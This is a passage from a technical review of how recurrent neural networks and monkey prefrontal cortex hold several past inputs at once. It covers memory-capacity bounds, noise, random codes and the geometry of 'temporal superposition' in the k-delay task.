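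The researchers then tested decoders trained on one object's arrival on the arrival of other objects. Accuracy barely changed, so all objects enter through the same subspace, which is evidence against a separate series of subspaces for each object. They also fitted rotations that map the decoders for one age onto those for another. A rotation fitted to one object also worked for another object of the same age, but the rotation for one time step couldn't replace the rotation for the next.

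This resembles the arrangement in the variable binding circuit, whose variables are also defined by age. It also supports the circuit independently, because another group found it, using image inputs and both gated and plain networks. The rotations differ from step to step, but this is compatible with the circuit applying the same W_hh every time. Each rotation was fitted only to the few directions that the decoders use at one age, so it doesn't show how W_hh moves the directions for other ages. In a three-place shift, for instance, knowing that place 3 moves to place 2 doesn't determine where place 2 goes.

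The main evidence comes from decoding. In networks trained on several features, decoders could recover the features irrelevant to the current task with over 85% accuracy. Because a feature could be decoded even when the task didn't require it, Lei and colleagues added a causal test. In trials where the two objects matched, they pushed the hidden state across a decoder's boundary, as if to change the first object's feature. The probability of answering "match" dropped, so the direction affects the network's output. However, the probability of "non-match" stayed about the same, and the probability of no action rose. "Non-match" should have become more likely if the push had replaced one feature value with another, so the push may have damaged the memory instead of rewriting it.

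In plain networks, a decoder trained on one task generally worked on the others, so the tasks shared their feature subspaces, whereas in gated networks (GRUs and LSTMs) the subspaces were largely specific to each task. The directions for different feature values were also slightly less perpendicular in most of the recurrent networks than in the vision network that fed them, which is another reason not to assume that a rotation will find every feature.

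Lei and colleagues relate their result to a long dispute in psychology about working memory. Slot models hold that it has a limited number of separate places, one for each item, while resource models hold that items share a supply that the mind can divide in different ways. The researchers count the moving subspaces as support for resource models.

That conclusion seems too strong. The decoding tests measure whether an item stays in one place, while psychologists mainly disagree about how capacity is divided. The repeat-copy circuit moves its contents at every step, but it is still very slot-like because it has a fixed number of variable memories that don't interfere with each other. Deciding between the models would require adding items and measuring whether the older ones become less precise. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that their subspaces are slot-like, but add that the subspaces may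 overlap because they share the same neurons.

Whether memories move may also depend on the task. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained networks to remember two angles, wait for a signal after a variable delay, and then output the angles in order. Each angle lies on a circle, so the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The torus kept its shape during the delay. At recall, the network compressed whichever angle it didn't need at that moment and aligned the other with the readout. In N-back and repeat copy, an item's age determines when the network will use it, so it is useful to move items at every step. When the delay is unpredictable, there is less reason to move anything before the signal. The linear circuit only copies and recombines values, so it doesn't include this compression. Pellegrino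 and Chadwick caution that different networks can produce the same geometry, so we can't infer the mechanism from the shape alone.

### Sequences in monkey prefrontal cortex

Recordings from monkeys show a similar separation. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022), monkeys saw three targets one after another, out of six arranged in a hexagon. After a delay, they had to look at the three targets in the same order. According to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, activity during the delay separated into three nearly perpendicular two-dimensional subspaces, one for each rank (first, second or third). Within each subspace, the six possible targets formed a hexagon like the one on the screen. Six dimensions were therefore enough to hold all three items at once.

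This looks much like a set of variable memories, but a target's rank stays the same as later targets arrive, while its age changes. After three targets, the first is always the oldest, so activity during the delay alone can't distinguish fixed slots from subspaces that track age. Distinguishing them would require following the first target's activity while the second and third arrive, or comparing sequences of different lengths.

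Perpendicular subspaces can also occupy separate neurons. If one group of neurons held the first target and another group held the second, their subspaces would be perpendicular because the groups don't overlap. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* describes individual neurons that respond to a particular location at a particular place in the sequence. This representation is less mixed than the scrambled hidden state of the repeat-copy network. The paper also reports later work in which the subspaces for different steps weren't independent. Correlations between neurons reflected the structure of the task, even while the animals rested.

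*Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* reports that when a monkey had only one location to remember, its neural activity pattern changed while it took in the location but became stable later in the delay, so that a decoder trained at one moment worked at another. In the N-back networks, decoders trained at an object's arrival worked poorly at later times, but those networks had to take in new objects at every step. In the monkey recordings, the distances between the patterns for eight locations stayed much the same from the early period to the delay, with a correlation of 0.91. A rotation would preserve these distances, though other changes could nearly preserve them too.

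Behaviour gives some indication that such subspaces matter. In *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020) found one subspace in monkeys' lateral prefrontal cortex for the remembered target and another for the planned movement. Both contained less information on trials where the monkey made an error, as we would expect if the animal relied on them. But a lapse of attention could weaken the subspaces and separately cause the error. The recordings can establish that the items are present together in separable directions. To show that the monkey uses those directions, an experimenter would have to change the activity along one of them and find that the monkey looks at a different target in that position, with the other targets unaffected.

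## How many past inputs can a hidden state hold?

A single neuron could hold a sequence of any length if its activity had unlimited precision. Suppose each input is a digit from 0 to 9, and at every step the neuron divides its activity by 10 and adds the new digit. After the inputs 3, 1 and 4, its activity is 4.13, whose digits are the inputs from newest to oldest. But an error of 0.01 corrupts the oldest digit. A linear readout also can't separate the digits, because it can only rescale the number, and splitting a number into its digits is nonlinear.

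How much a hidden state can hold depends on the inputs, the noise and the kind of decoder. A limit on the best possible decoder applies to every network of a given kind, whatever its weights, so training affects only how close a network gets to that limit.

### The linear limit

Jaeger (2002), in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, measures memory with the k-delay task, in which the network must output the input it received k steps earlier. The inputs are independent random numbers, and each delay has its own linear readout of the same hidden state. For each delay he computes r², the squared correlation between the readout and the correct past input. This is the share of the input's variance that the readout recovers, so it is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none. Memory capacity is the sum over all delays:

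MC = Σₖ r²(u(t−k), yₖ(t))

Jaeger reports that this sum never exceeds N, the number of neurons, and that a linear network with random weights reaches N with probability one. His sum starts at k = 1, but the examples here also include the current input (k = 0).

By this measure, the digit neuron has a capacity of exactly 1. Its best linear readouts recover 99% of the variance of the newest digit, 0.99% of the one before, 0.0099% of the one before that, and so on, which adds up to 1.

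White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derive the total r² over past inputs for linear networks. The hidden state's variance limits this total. In coordinates where the hidden state has a variance of 1 in every direction, its total variance is N, and each past input contributes variance equal to its r². Together, these contributions can't exceed the total variance, so the r² values add up to at most N.

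In the earlier example of three numbers in two neurons, suppose a lies along (1, 1)/√2, b along (1, −1)/√2 and c along (1, 0), and each number has a variance of 1. The first neuron then has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1. Dividing the first neuron's activity by √2 makes the variances equal and changes the direction of a to (0.50, 0.71). The squared length of this new direction, 0.75, is the fraction of a's variance that the best linear readout can recover. The fraction is also 0.75 for b, and it is 0.50 for c, for a total of 2. Adding c didn't increase the total capacity, but it reduced how much of a and b can be recovered.

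An input made of eight independent numbers needs eight units of capacity, so 64 neurons can hold at most eight such inputs completely, including the newest. They could instead hold half the variance of each of 16 inputs.

Partial recovery may be enough when every number is −1 or 1. If a state lost one of its 64 dimensions and the loss were spread evenly over 64 stored numbers, linear readouts would still recover 98% of each number's variance, and the readouts would almost always have the right sign. This may partly explain how the 64-neuron repeat-copy networks reached 97% accuracy without the predicted number of lasting eigenvalues.

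A nonlinear decoder can do better than the linear limit when the inputs are digits or signs. But if the inputs are normally distributed and the network is linear, the decoder with the smallest squared error is linear, so the limit applies to every decoder.

Jaeger also reports that a linear readout of a linear network never recovers an older input better than a newer one. Each new state is a weighted combination of the previous state and the new input. Since the new input is unrelated to earlier ones, a linear readout can't recover more of an old input from the new state than it could from the previous state.

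### When full capacity is unusable

In a linear network, the feature direction of age s is the direction in which the input arrives, multiplied s times by W_hh. *Memory of Recurrent Networks* describes a proof that the capacity equals the number of linearly independent feature directions across all ages. With random weights, this number is almost always N.

Measured capacities are often lower. In one of Jaeger's examples, a random linear network with 400 neurons had a measured capacity of only about 120, which he attributes to rounding errors. If a network halves a stored value at every step, for example, recovering the value after 20 steps means multiplying it and any error by about a million. White and colleagues similarly conclude that the full capacity of large random networks is unusable, because it requires readout weights that grow exponentially.

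A recurrent matrix that nearly preserves the lengths of vectors avoids this problem. Jaeger measured a capacity close to 400 in a network with such a matrix. When he rescaled the matrix so that its largest eigenvalue had a magnitude of 0.999, the capacity was still close to 400 but was spread over many more delays. The network then kept traces of inputs from well over 400 steps earlier, but it recovered only about half the variance of even the most recent inputs.

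Replacing the linear units with tanh units reduced the capacity. The state of a tanh network also contains nonlinear combinations of inputs, and the variance they take up is unavailable for recalling single inputs. Small inputs reduce this loss because they keep tanh nearly linear. Jaeger tested this with a 20-neuron network and inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. At a delay of 20 steps, input weights of ±0.1 gave a mean squared error of 0.12, worse than the 0.083 from always outputting zero. Input weights of ±0.001 reduced the error to 0.0063.

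Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) argue that this dependence on scale undermines the measure. They show that changing only the scale of the inputs can move a random nonlinear network's capacity anywhere between the known lower and upper bounds. Random linear networks almost always have the maximum capacity, so the measure doesn't distinguish between them. They conclude that the existing definition has "no practical value". This is a good reason not to rank networks by their capacity, but the upper bound still limits what linear readouts can do.

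### How noise lowers the limit

White and colleagues compare two kinds of linear network, adding independent noise with variance ε to every neuron at every step. The input has variance 1.

The first is a distributed shift register, which is the copying part of the variable binding circuit without the rule f. It has N perpendicular directions and discards the value on the last one at each step. Each step adds more noise, so if the stored values don't shrink along the way, the recoverable share of an input from k steps ago is

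r²(k) = 1 / (1 + ε(k + 1)), for k < N

With ε = 0.01, a readout recovers 99% of the variance of the newest input and 50% of the variance of the input from 99 steps ago. Using more than 100 neurons would extend the memory only to older inputs, whose readouts would be mostly noise.

The second network uses a random orthogonal matrix, which discards nothing, so old inputs and noise keep circulating. The network must therefore shrink its state slightly at every step, which also weakens the inputs it should keep. In a large network with a small fixed ε, the best amount of shrinking keeps r² above one half for about 1/(2.718ε) steps. For ε = 0.01, this is about 37 steps, and adding neurons doesn't increase it.

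White and colleagues find that the length of memory can grow in proportion to N only if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This condition is less demanding than it sounds, because they fix the length of the input vector at 1, so each neuron's share of the signal also shrinks as N grows. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) instead give each neuron a fixed amount of signal, and find that capacity can grow in proportion to N at a fixed noise level. The two results agree once the signal is scaled the same way in both.

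However, the networks of Frady and colleagues need neurons whose range of activity grows with N, because a longer memory sums more inputs. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) assumed that the neurons' range is limited and that noise is proportional to it. Frady and colleagues report that capacity then grows only as √N, so doubling the memory requires four times as many neurons.

Mixing the stored values across neurons makes the memory less fragile. In a delay line where each neuron holds one delay, losing one neuron cuts the line. White and colleagues removed neurons from their orthogonal network and found that its capacity didn't change drastically if they retrained the readouts, but fell substantially without retraining.

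### Sparse inputs

If most inputs are zero, a nonlinear decoder can recover a sequence with more inputs than there are neurons. The decoder looks for an input history that could have produced the observed state and has very few nonzero inputs. This method, called compressed sensing, relies on sparsity just as the example of three numbers in two neurons did, but on a larger scale.

Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2010) applied this method to memory in recurrent networks, and Charles, Rozell and colleagues (2017) analysed inputs made of several numbers. Frady and colleagues summarise the later results as follows. For a given accuracy, the number of neurons must grow in proportion to

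M p (log M)^ℓ

where M is the length of the sequence, p is the probability that an input is nonzero, and ℓ is a constant power. A sequence of 10,000 inputs with p = 0.01 has about 100 nonzero inputs. If ℓ and the constant of proportionality were both 1, about 920 neurons would be enough to recover it. That is far fewer than 10,000 but more than 100, since the state must also determine when the nonzero inputs arrived.

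This doesn't contradict Jaeger's bound, which applies only to linear readouts. A practical drawback is that the decoder has to reconstruct the entire history to recover even a single input.

### Recalling symbols from random codes

Frady and colleagues calculate how accurately a network can recall symbols from a sum of random codes. Suppose there are D symbols, each symbol's code has N entries, each −1 or 1, and the recurrent matrix is a permutation, which only rearranges the entries of the state. The decoder undoes the last K permutations, then picks the code whose dot product with the result is largest.

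The correct code matches itself in all N entries, which contributes N to its dot product. Each of the other M − 1 symbols in the state contributes a sum of N random signs, with an average of zero and a variance of N. This interference is called crosstalk, and its total variance is about NM. The ratio of the signal to the crosstalk's standard deviation is therefore

s = N / √(NM) = √(N/M)

The dot products for the wrong codes contain only crosstalk, which is close to normally distributed because it is the sum of many small terms. The decoder is right when the correct code's dot product is larger than all D − 1 others, which has probability

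p = ∫ g(x) G(x + s)^(D−1) dx

Here g is the standard normal density and G(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With N = 1,600 neurons, M = 100 stored symbols and D = 27 possible symbols (26 letters and a space), s = 4 and the decoder recalls about 96% of the symbols correctly. With 400 stored symbols, s = 2 and accuracy falls to about 51%, compared with 4% for guessing. But the longer sequence yields more total information, about 580 bits compared with 435. Frady and colleagues find that the maximum for a 27-symbol alphabet is nearly 0.4 bits per neuron, at sequence lengths where the decoder gets many symbols wrong.

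Each symbol enters the network as a vector of 27 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so 100 symbols contain 2,700 numbers. The hidden state has only 1,600 dimensions, so it holds them in bottleneck superposition. Recall still works well because exactly one of each symbol's 27 numbers is 1, so the decoder can pick the one with the largest dot product, which is a nonlinear step.

For arbitrary numbers there is no such step to correct errors. The ratio of signal variance to crosstalk variance is then N divided by the number of stored values. With 64 values in 64 neurons the two variances are equal, so the simple readout recovers only half the variance of each value. The loss occurs because this readout uses each code as its own reading vector, although random codes aren't exactly perpendicular. Frady and colleagues also test the best linear readout, which corrects for the overlaps. It recovers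 the values almost exactly when there are somewhat fewer values than neurons, but it is little better than the simple readout when there are more. The change occurs where superposition as a sum becomes bottleneck superposition.

The theory also assumes that the permutation gives each step an unrelated address, but every permutation eventually repeats. One that moves all N entries around a single ring, for example, returns them to their starting positions after N steps, so two symbols that arrive N steps apart share an address. Frady and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is too optimistic for extremely long sequences with few symbols.

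### Forgetting in an endless stream

With a permutation, the network recalls old and new symbols equally well. This is best for a finite sequence that starts from an empty state. But in an endless stream the crosstalk keeps growing, and eventually the network can't recall anything. Multiplying the state by a number λ slightly below 1 at every step prevents this, at the cost of making older symbols harder to recall. After a long stream, the signal ratio for the symbol from K steps ago is

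s(K) = λᴷ √(N(1 − λ²))

The table applies this formula to 1,600 neurons, 27 symbols and λ = 0.99.

| Steps since the symbol arrived | Signal ratio s | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.64 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 3.41 | 90% |
| 100 | 2.07 | 53% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 14% |

A larger λ would lengthen the memory but make recall of the newest symbols less reliable. The best λ therefore depends on the number of neurons and the size of the alphabet.

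Neurons that saturate have nearly the same effect. Frady and colleagues kept λ at 1 but clipped each neuron's activity at a maximum size, so that new symbols gradually overwrote old ones. With codes of −1 and 1, clipping at ±12 gives about the same rate of forgetting as λ = 0.99. Tanh neurons behave similarly when their rate of forgetting is the same.

Saturation doesn't always cause forgetting, though. The tanh neuron with a feedback weight of 1.1 kept the sign of its input indefinitely. The random-code networks have no such feedback because their recurrent weights only rearrange the state.

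### Do learned codes hold more than random ones?

In their 2017 paper, Frady and colleagues reported that a trained network recalled symbols no better than their theory predicted for random codes. They qualified this in the 2018 version, where they trained the input and readout weights of a linear network with 500 neurons by gradient descent and kept its recurrent matrix fixed. For a small alphabet, the trained network did better than random codes with the simple readout, but only as well as random codes with the best linear readout. For a larger alphabet, all three performed equally well.

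The improvement therefore came from the readout, and learning the codes added nothing. But the recurrent matrix, which moves stored values, stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show whether a network that learns its recurrent weights, as repeat-copy networks do, would hold more.

### When the delay is longer than the state

A network that only has to output the input from K steps ago could in principle ignore all the others. François, Orvieto and Bach (2025), in *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that a linear network can't do this if it has too few dimensions. With N dimensions and independent inputs of variance 1, its mean squared error is at least

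1 − N/(K + 1)

The same bound follows from Jaeger's two results. The network recalls the input at each of the K + 1 delays from 0 to K at least as well as at delay K. The r² values for these delays add up to at most N, so the r² for delay K can't exceed N/(K + 1). With N = 50 dimensions and a delay of K = 499 steps, the network can recover at most 10% of the input's variance, even if training optimises it for that delay alone.

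François and colleagues also construct a network that, for long delays, recovers about half as much variance as the bound allows. It returns a weighted average of the inputs around the right time, rather than a single input. The average spans about K/N steps, or about 10 steps for a delay of K = 500 and N = 50 dimensions. They call this trade-off an uncertainty principle, because with a fixed number of dimensions the network can recall older inputs only by averaging over more of them.

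The blur comes from the network's eigenvalues. They all have the same magnitude, slightly below 1, and their angles are 180°/K apart. With 51 dimensions and a delay K of 500, the angles range only from −9° to 9°, whereas the eigenvalues for repeat copy are spaced around the whole circle. The small angles produce slow oscillations, which can follow slow changes in the input but not rapid ones.

Averaging does less harm when neighbouring inputs are similar. François and colleagues also consider inputs whose correlation is ρᵏ when they are k steps apart. With 50 dimensions and a delay of 500, an ideal filter that kept exactly the range of frequencies their network covers would recover about 5% of the variance of independent inputs, but about 62% when ρ = 0.9.

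In an experiment with 128 dimensions and a delay of 1,300 steps, some networks started training with eigenvalues at evenly spaced angles and others with eigenvalues at random angles. The advantage of even spacing grew as the correlation increased.

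## How does superposition in a recurrent state differ from superposition in a feedforward network?

A large enough feedforward network can always avoid bottleneck superposition, because it has a fixed number of features to represent. In a recurrent network, every time step adds another input to the history, as Sharma (2025) points out in *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*. However large the network is, it must eventually either forget some inputs or store more of them than it has dimensions.

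Sharma and colleagues call the second outcome temporal superposition and the feedforward kind spatial superposition. Unlike a feedforward network, a recurrent network also has to record when each input arrived and keep most of what it stores out of the output until later.

### The same input at different ages

Take a linear network whose input is one number per step and whose state starts at zero. Its hidden state is

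h(t) = w₀ u(t) + w₁ u(t−1) + w₂ u(t−2) + …, where wₛ = (W_hh)ˢ W_uh

The vector wₛ is the feature direction for an input that arrived s steps ago. An input enters along w₀, lies along w₁ one step later, and so on. The coefficient is the input's value, so the state 3w₀ means that a 3 has just arrived, and the state 3w₂ means that a 3 arrived two steps ago.

An input has to move before the next one enters along the same direction, as in the shift networks of Keller and colleagues. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) describes this movement in networks trained to report the orientations of two lines shown one after the other. While a network took in the second orientation, it moved the first to a different subspace. The paper argues that any working memory that receives a sequence through a single channel must do something similar. Its networks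 had room to keep the two orientations in perpendicular subspaces, so they didn't need temporal superposition.

If each input has d numbers and the network must output them k steps later, it has to keep d(k + 1) values at once. Shi and colleagues call these feature-age pairs. Eight numbers with a delay of 7 steps make 64 pairs, as many as in the main repeat-copy experiment. Ten numbers with a delay of 2 steps make 30 pairs, and a network with 10 neurons can't give them all independent directions. Shi and colleagues add that the count covers only the values that must remain available, and a trained network may drop some of them.

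### One matrix sets every direction

In the feedforward test network of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has its own column of weights, so training can move one feature's direction without moving the others. In a recurrent network, the recurrent weight matrix W_hh generates every direction after the first, w₀.

This is no restriction at first. With N dimensions and one-number inputs, a matrix can send N independent directions to any N targets, so the network can place w₀ to w_N almost anywhere. After that it has no choice left. In two dimensions, for example, every further direction follows from the previous two:

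wₛ₊₂ = T wₛ₊₁ − D wₛ

Here T is the trace of W_hh (the sum of its diagonal entries) and D is its determinant. The directions can therefore be chosen freely only until about the point where they outnumber the dimensions.

The output follows the same rule. Let r be the readout vector, and let aₛ = r · wₛ be the output that an input of 1 produces at age s. A network that perfectly delays its input by three steps has a₃ = 1 and every other aₛ equal to zero. A two-dimensional network can't do this, because if a₀ and a₁ are zero, then a₂ is zero, and so are a₃ and every later aₛ. In N dimensions, N zeros in a row make every later aₛ zero, so a perfect delay of k steps needs at least k + 1 dimensions, as the bound of François and colleagues also implies. A shift register with k + 1 dimensions is enough, and Sharma checks that it makes no errors.

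A linear feedforward network short of space can drop the less important features, but a recurrent network can't drop ages. An input due at age 3 has to pass through ages 0, 1 and 2, and if the network erases it at age 1, nothing is left to output. This is why overlapping directions appear even in linear recurrent networks.

This counts as superposition by the test of Elhage and colleagues, but not always by the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, because a linear network with too few dimensions for its inputs may recover none of them well.

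Generating directions from a single matrix is much more limiting in two dimensions, but it needn't be a problem in a large state. The random-code networks of Frady and colleagues also use one matrix, a permutation, and in thousands of dimensions it can produce long series of nearly perpendicular directions.

### The k-delay task

Jaeger used the k-delay task to measure how much a network retains, with a separate readout for each delay. Sharma and colleagues instead chose one delay k and trained the recurrent weights for that delay, with one readout for each number in the input. The correct output is zero for the first k steps and then u(t−k), the input from k steps earlier.

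With k = 0, the network only has to return its current input, and the task becomes the feedforward one of Elhage and colleagues. With a larger k, the network has to return the input from k steps earlier and store the k inputs that came after it, but it no longer needs anything older. Most of the experiments use one-number inputs and two neurons, so temporal superposition begins at k = 2, when the two neurons have to represent three inputs.

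### How stored inputs get confused

Projection interference occurs when a stored input reaches the output at the wrong age because its direction isn't perpendicular to the readout. If a₁ = 0.4, an input of 1 adds 0.4 to the output one step after it arrives, and the output alone doesn't distinguish this from a smaller input that is due at that step. In a feedforward network, one feature leaks into another feature's output at the same moment, while in a recurrent network a feature can also leak into its own output at a different moment.

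Composition interference occurs when several stored inputs add up to a state that resembles a different one. It requires at least two nonzero inputs. It doesn't involve the readout, because the confusion is already in the state.

Suppose W_hh rotates the state by 60 degrees at every step without shrinking it. The directions w₀ and w₂ are then 120 degrees apart, and their sum is exactly w₁. Two inputs of 1 that arrive two steps apart therefore leave the same state as a single input of 1 at the step between them. If later inputs are the same, the two histories produce the same states from then on, so no readout can distinguish them.

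In the static pentagon, two features together resemble a third. In the recurrent network, a feature's occurrences at two times together resemble its occurrence at a third time, so the network identifies the right feature but gets its timing wrong. Sharma describes this as time-shifting.

### What the loss rewards

Sharma and colleagues calculate the expected squared error of any linear network on this task. They assume that the inputs are independent and that each is nonzero with probability p. The nonzero values have mean μ and mean square ν. (They call ν the variance in the main text but use the mean square in the derivation.) At each step after the first k, the expected error is the sum of four terms.

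| Term | Formula | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Task benefit | pν (aₖ − 1)² | The due input reaches the output at full size |
| Projection interference | pν Σ aₛ² over all s ≠ k | Inputs of other ages don't reach the output |
| Mean correction | −2p²μ² Σ aₛ over all s ≠ k | Inputs of other ages reach the output with positive weight |
| Composition interference | p²μ² Σ aₛ aₛ′ over all s ≠ s′ | Inputs of different ages reach the output with opposite signs and cancel |

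Mean correction is the least obvious of these, because it rewards the same leaks that projection interference penalises. If 30% of the inputs are nonzero and those average 0.5, the correct output averages 0.15. A network with no bias can only raise its average output by letting inputs through, so some leakage at the wrong ages helps it reach that average.

The formula is easier to understand after a rearrangement, which the researchers use in a proof:

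(pν − p²μ²) [(aₖ − 1)² + Σ aₛ² over all s ≠ k] + p²μ² (Σ aₛ over all s − 1)²

The factor in front of the square brackets is the variance of the input. The last term penalises an output with the wrong average, and the average is right when the aₛ add up to 1. A bias can correct the average instead. Sharma shows that, with the best bias and very long sequences, only the bracketed term remains. When he trained a network with a bias on sequences of 20 steps, it learned nearly the value he predicted.

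The composition term is therefore a poor measure of composition interference as defined above. If the inputs average zero, the term is zero, even though with a 60-degree rotation two inputs together still look like a third. The resulting errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel on average in this term, and the loss they cause is counted under projection interference.

As inputs become sparser, the last two terms shrink much faster than the first two because they contain p² instead of p. For nonzero values spread evenly between 0 and 1, pν is 0.033 and p²μ² is 0.0025 when a tenth of the inputs are nonzero. When a hundredth are nonzero, pν is 0.0033 and p²μ² is 0.000025. Sharma and colleagues extend the formula to inputs with several numbers but still assume independence. Correlated sequences, such as most text or speech, would add further terms.

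### How a linear network learns the task

Sharma and colleagues tracked these terms while training a two-neuron linear network on the 3-delay task, using 50,000 sequences of 20 steps in which about 10% of the inputs were nonzero. The measured loss closely matched the formula and fell in stages.

Early in training, the feature directions for inputs of all ages lined up with the readout. The output became a decaying sum of recent inputs, including the due input, so the task error fell while interference grew. After a plateau, w₀ began to turn away from the readout and the other directions followed, spreading out in order of age. The due input then affected the output more than any other. The composition term fell, but projection interference rose.

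The eigenvalues of W_hh show what changed.

| Training step | Eigenvalues | Rotation per time step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 and −0.20 | none |
| 12,500 | 0.83 and 0.13 | none |
| 14,700 | 0.63 and 0.52 | none |
| 15,000 | 0.59 ± 0.13i | 12° |
| 17,500 | 0.68 ± 0.37i | 29° |

At step 12,500, one eigenvalue is much larger than the other, so repeated multiplication turns every vector towards the same line. Along that line, an input of 1 shrinks to 0.83 at the next step, so the network can't distinguish it from a new, smaller input of 0.83.

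The two eigenvalues then converge and become a complex pair, so in suitable coordinates W_hh rotates and shrinks the state. By step 17,500, each time step rotates a stored input by about 29 degrees and shrinks it to 77% of its length. The feature directions spiral into the origin, and after 12 steps an input has about 5% of its original length.

The rotation separates inputs of different ages, and the shrinking removes old ones. If old inputs didn't fade, their interference would build up as the sequence went on. Sharma and colleagues show that the average error stays finite on endless sequences only if every eigenvalue is below 1 in magnitude, except for weights that satisfy certain conditions exactly. The repeat-copy networks of Karuvally and colleagues had lasting eigenvalues of magnitude 1 or more, but they received no new values after the input phase, so interference didn't keep building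 up.

Linear networks can also forget abruptly, as the shift register does. But if a linear network with an N-dimensional state ever erases an input completely, it does so within N steps. If the delay is N or longer, the input would be gone by the time it was needed, so the network has to forget gradually.

To check whether a spiral is the best arrangement, the researchers fixed the trace and determinant of W_hh at each point on a grid of values and trained the remaining weights. A shrinking rotation performed best in all six combinations of two delays (2 and 4) and three levels of sparsity. When inputs were less sparse, rotations of less than 90 degrees did better than larger ones because all the aₛ must add up to 1. With a small rotation, inputs close in age to the one due reach the output with the same sign and add to the total, whereas with a rotation near 180 degrees the signs alternate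 and the contributions mostly cancel.

In the best network for the 2-delay task with 30% of inputs nonzero, projection interference was 0.48, nearly as large as the task error of 0.54, but a mean correction of −0.35 offset much of the projection interference. Composition interference was 0.13.

These results describe the best solutions, which most trained networks didn't reach. Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 linear networks for each of 12 combinations of delay and sparsity, and checked whether the rotation and shrinking fell within the expected range. Between 11% and 31% of the networks passed, depending on the combination, with the lowest shares at a delay of 7. The researchers say that gradient descent has great difficulty training networks with only two neurons, and that many networks settled into oscillations that were better than nothing but not optimal. The test didn't measure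 how often larger networks find good arrangements, so the low pass rate is weak evidence about them.

### Why the directions don't form a square

Sharma asks why the network trained on the 3-delay task didn't put its four useful ages at right angles, so that neighbouring ages wouldn't overlap. He leaves the question open, but we can answer it by working out the outputs.

Let W_hh rotate the state by 90 degrees and shrink it to 0.9 of its length at every step, and let w₀ = (1, 0). The next directions are

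w₁ = (0, 0.9), w₂ = (−0.81, 0), w₃ = (0, −0.729)

If the readout is w₃, the input of age 3 has a weight of a₃ = 0.729² = 0.531 in the output. Inputs of ages 0 and 2 are perpendicular to the readout and contribute nothing, but the input of age 1 points in the opposite direction, so a₁ = −0.656. By age 7, an input has rotated a full circle since age 3, so it reappears in the output with a weight of 0.349.

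A single input of 1 produces an output of −0.656 after one step and 0.531 after three, when the output is due. The output is then −0.430 after five steps and 0.349 after seven. The largest response comes two steps early and has the wrong sign. For inputs that average zero, the total error is 1.19 times that of a network that always outputs zero.

A weaker readout reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. For this matrix, T = 0 and D = 0.81, so the rule for outputs becomes aₛ₊₂ = −0.81 aₛ, and a₁ is larger in size than a₃ for any readout. The table compares this arrangement with the trained network's final eigenvalues, again for inputs that average zero. The "best readout" has the smallest squared error.

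| Age of the input | 90° rotation, readout w₃ | 90° rotation, best readout | Trained eigenvalues, best readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 1 | −0.656 | −0.279 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 3 (due) | 0.531 | 0.226 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | −0.430 | −0.183 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.349 | 0.148 | −0.02 |
| Error relative to always outputting zero | 1.19 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

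The smaller rotation spreads the response over neighbouring ages, so the network returns a blurred average of the inputs from around the right time. François and colleagues found the same kind of blur in larger linear networks with long delays. Because the loss squares each leak, several moderate leaks add less to the loss than one large leak. A single leak of 0.66 adds 0.43, while four leaks of 0.3 add 0.36 in total.

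Changing the shrinkage barely reduces the square's error, which can't go below 0.75. Over all rotations and shrinkages, the lowest error is just under 0.70, at a rotation of about 31 degrees or its mirror image of 149 degrees. The 31-degree rotation fits the roughly 30 degrees that Sharma observed between neighbouring ages.

Even the best two-neuron linear network therefore recovers only about 30% of the input's variance. A ReLU on the output makes a quarter turn more useful by setting the −0.656 and −0.430 to zero.

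### When the delay is unpredictable

A spiral suits a network that must output every input at the same age. Sharma and colleagues also trained two-neuron networks to start repeating the sequence on a cue, which came after a random delay of 0 to 10 steps. In many of the best networks, the feature directions for inputs of different ages lay along a single line and got shorter with age, instead of forming a spiral. Only length distinguished an old input from a new one, so a small recent input could be confused with a large older one.

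The researchers call these results preliminary because two neurons can't solve the task perfectly. The results are at least compatible with the networks of Pellegrino and Chadwick, which left two remembered angles in place until an unpredictable signal arrived.

### Are ages cheaper to store than features?

In the feedforward test network, every feature has its own readout, and the network reads them all at once. In the k-delay task with one-number inputs, a single readout serves k + 1 ages, only one of which is due for output at each step. Sharma suggests, as a hypothesis for future work, that ages may be fundamentally easier to store in superposition than features, because projection interference can occur only where there is a readout.

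With a linear readout, having only one output to disturb at a time does not necessarily reduce the total interference. Suppose a feedforward network stores five features as directions of length one in a pentagon. Each feature leaks into four wrong outputs, and the squares of those leaks add up to 1.5. Now suppose a recurrent state uses the same pentagon to store one input at five different ages, and a single output reads the input at one of those ages. The input leaks into that output at the other four ages, so its squared leaks also add up to 1.5 over the five steps, even if it disappears from the state straight afterwards.

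Unlike a feedforward network, which must read every feature immediately, a recurrent network doesn't need a separate readout for each input it is holding for later. It could pack these inputs together in parts of the hidden state that don't affect the output, provided that the recurrence can still retrieve each one on time. A linear recurrence has little freedom to exploit this advantage, because one matrix determines each input's whole path from arrival to output.

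The table compares the feedforward test network with a recurrent network on the k-delay task.

| | Feedforward superposition | Recurrent superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | More features than dimensions | More feature-age pairs than dimensions, even for a single feature |
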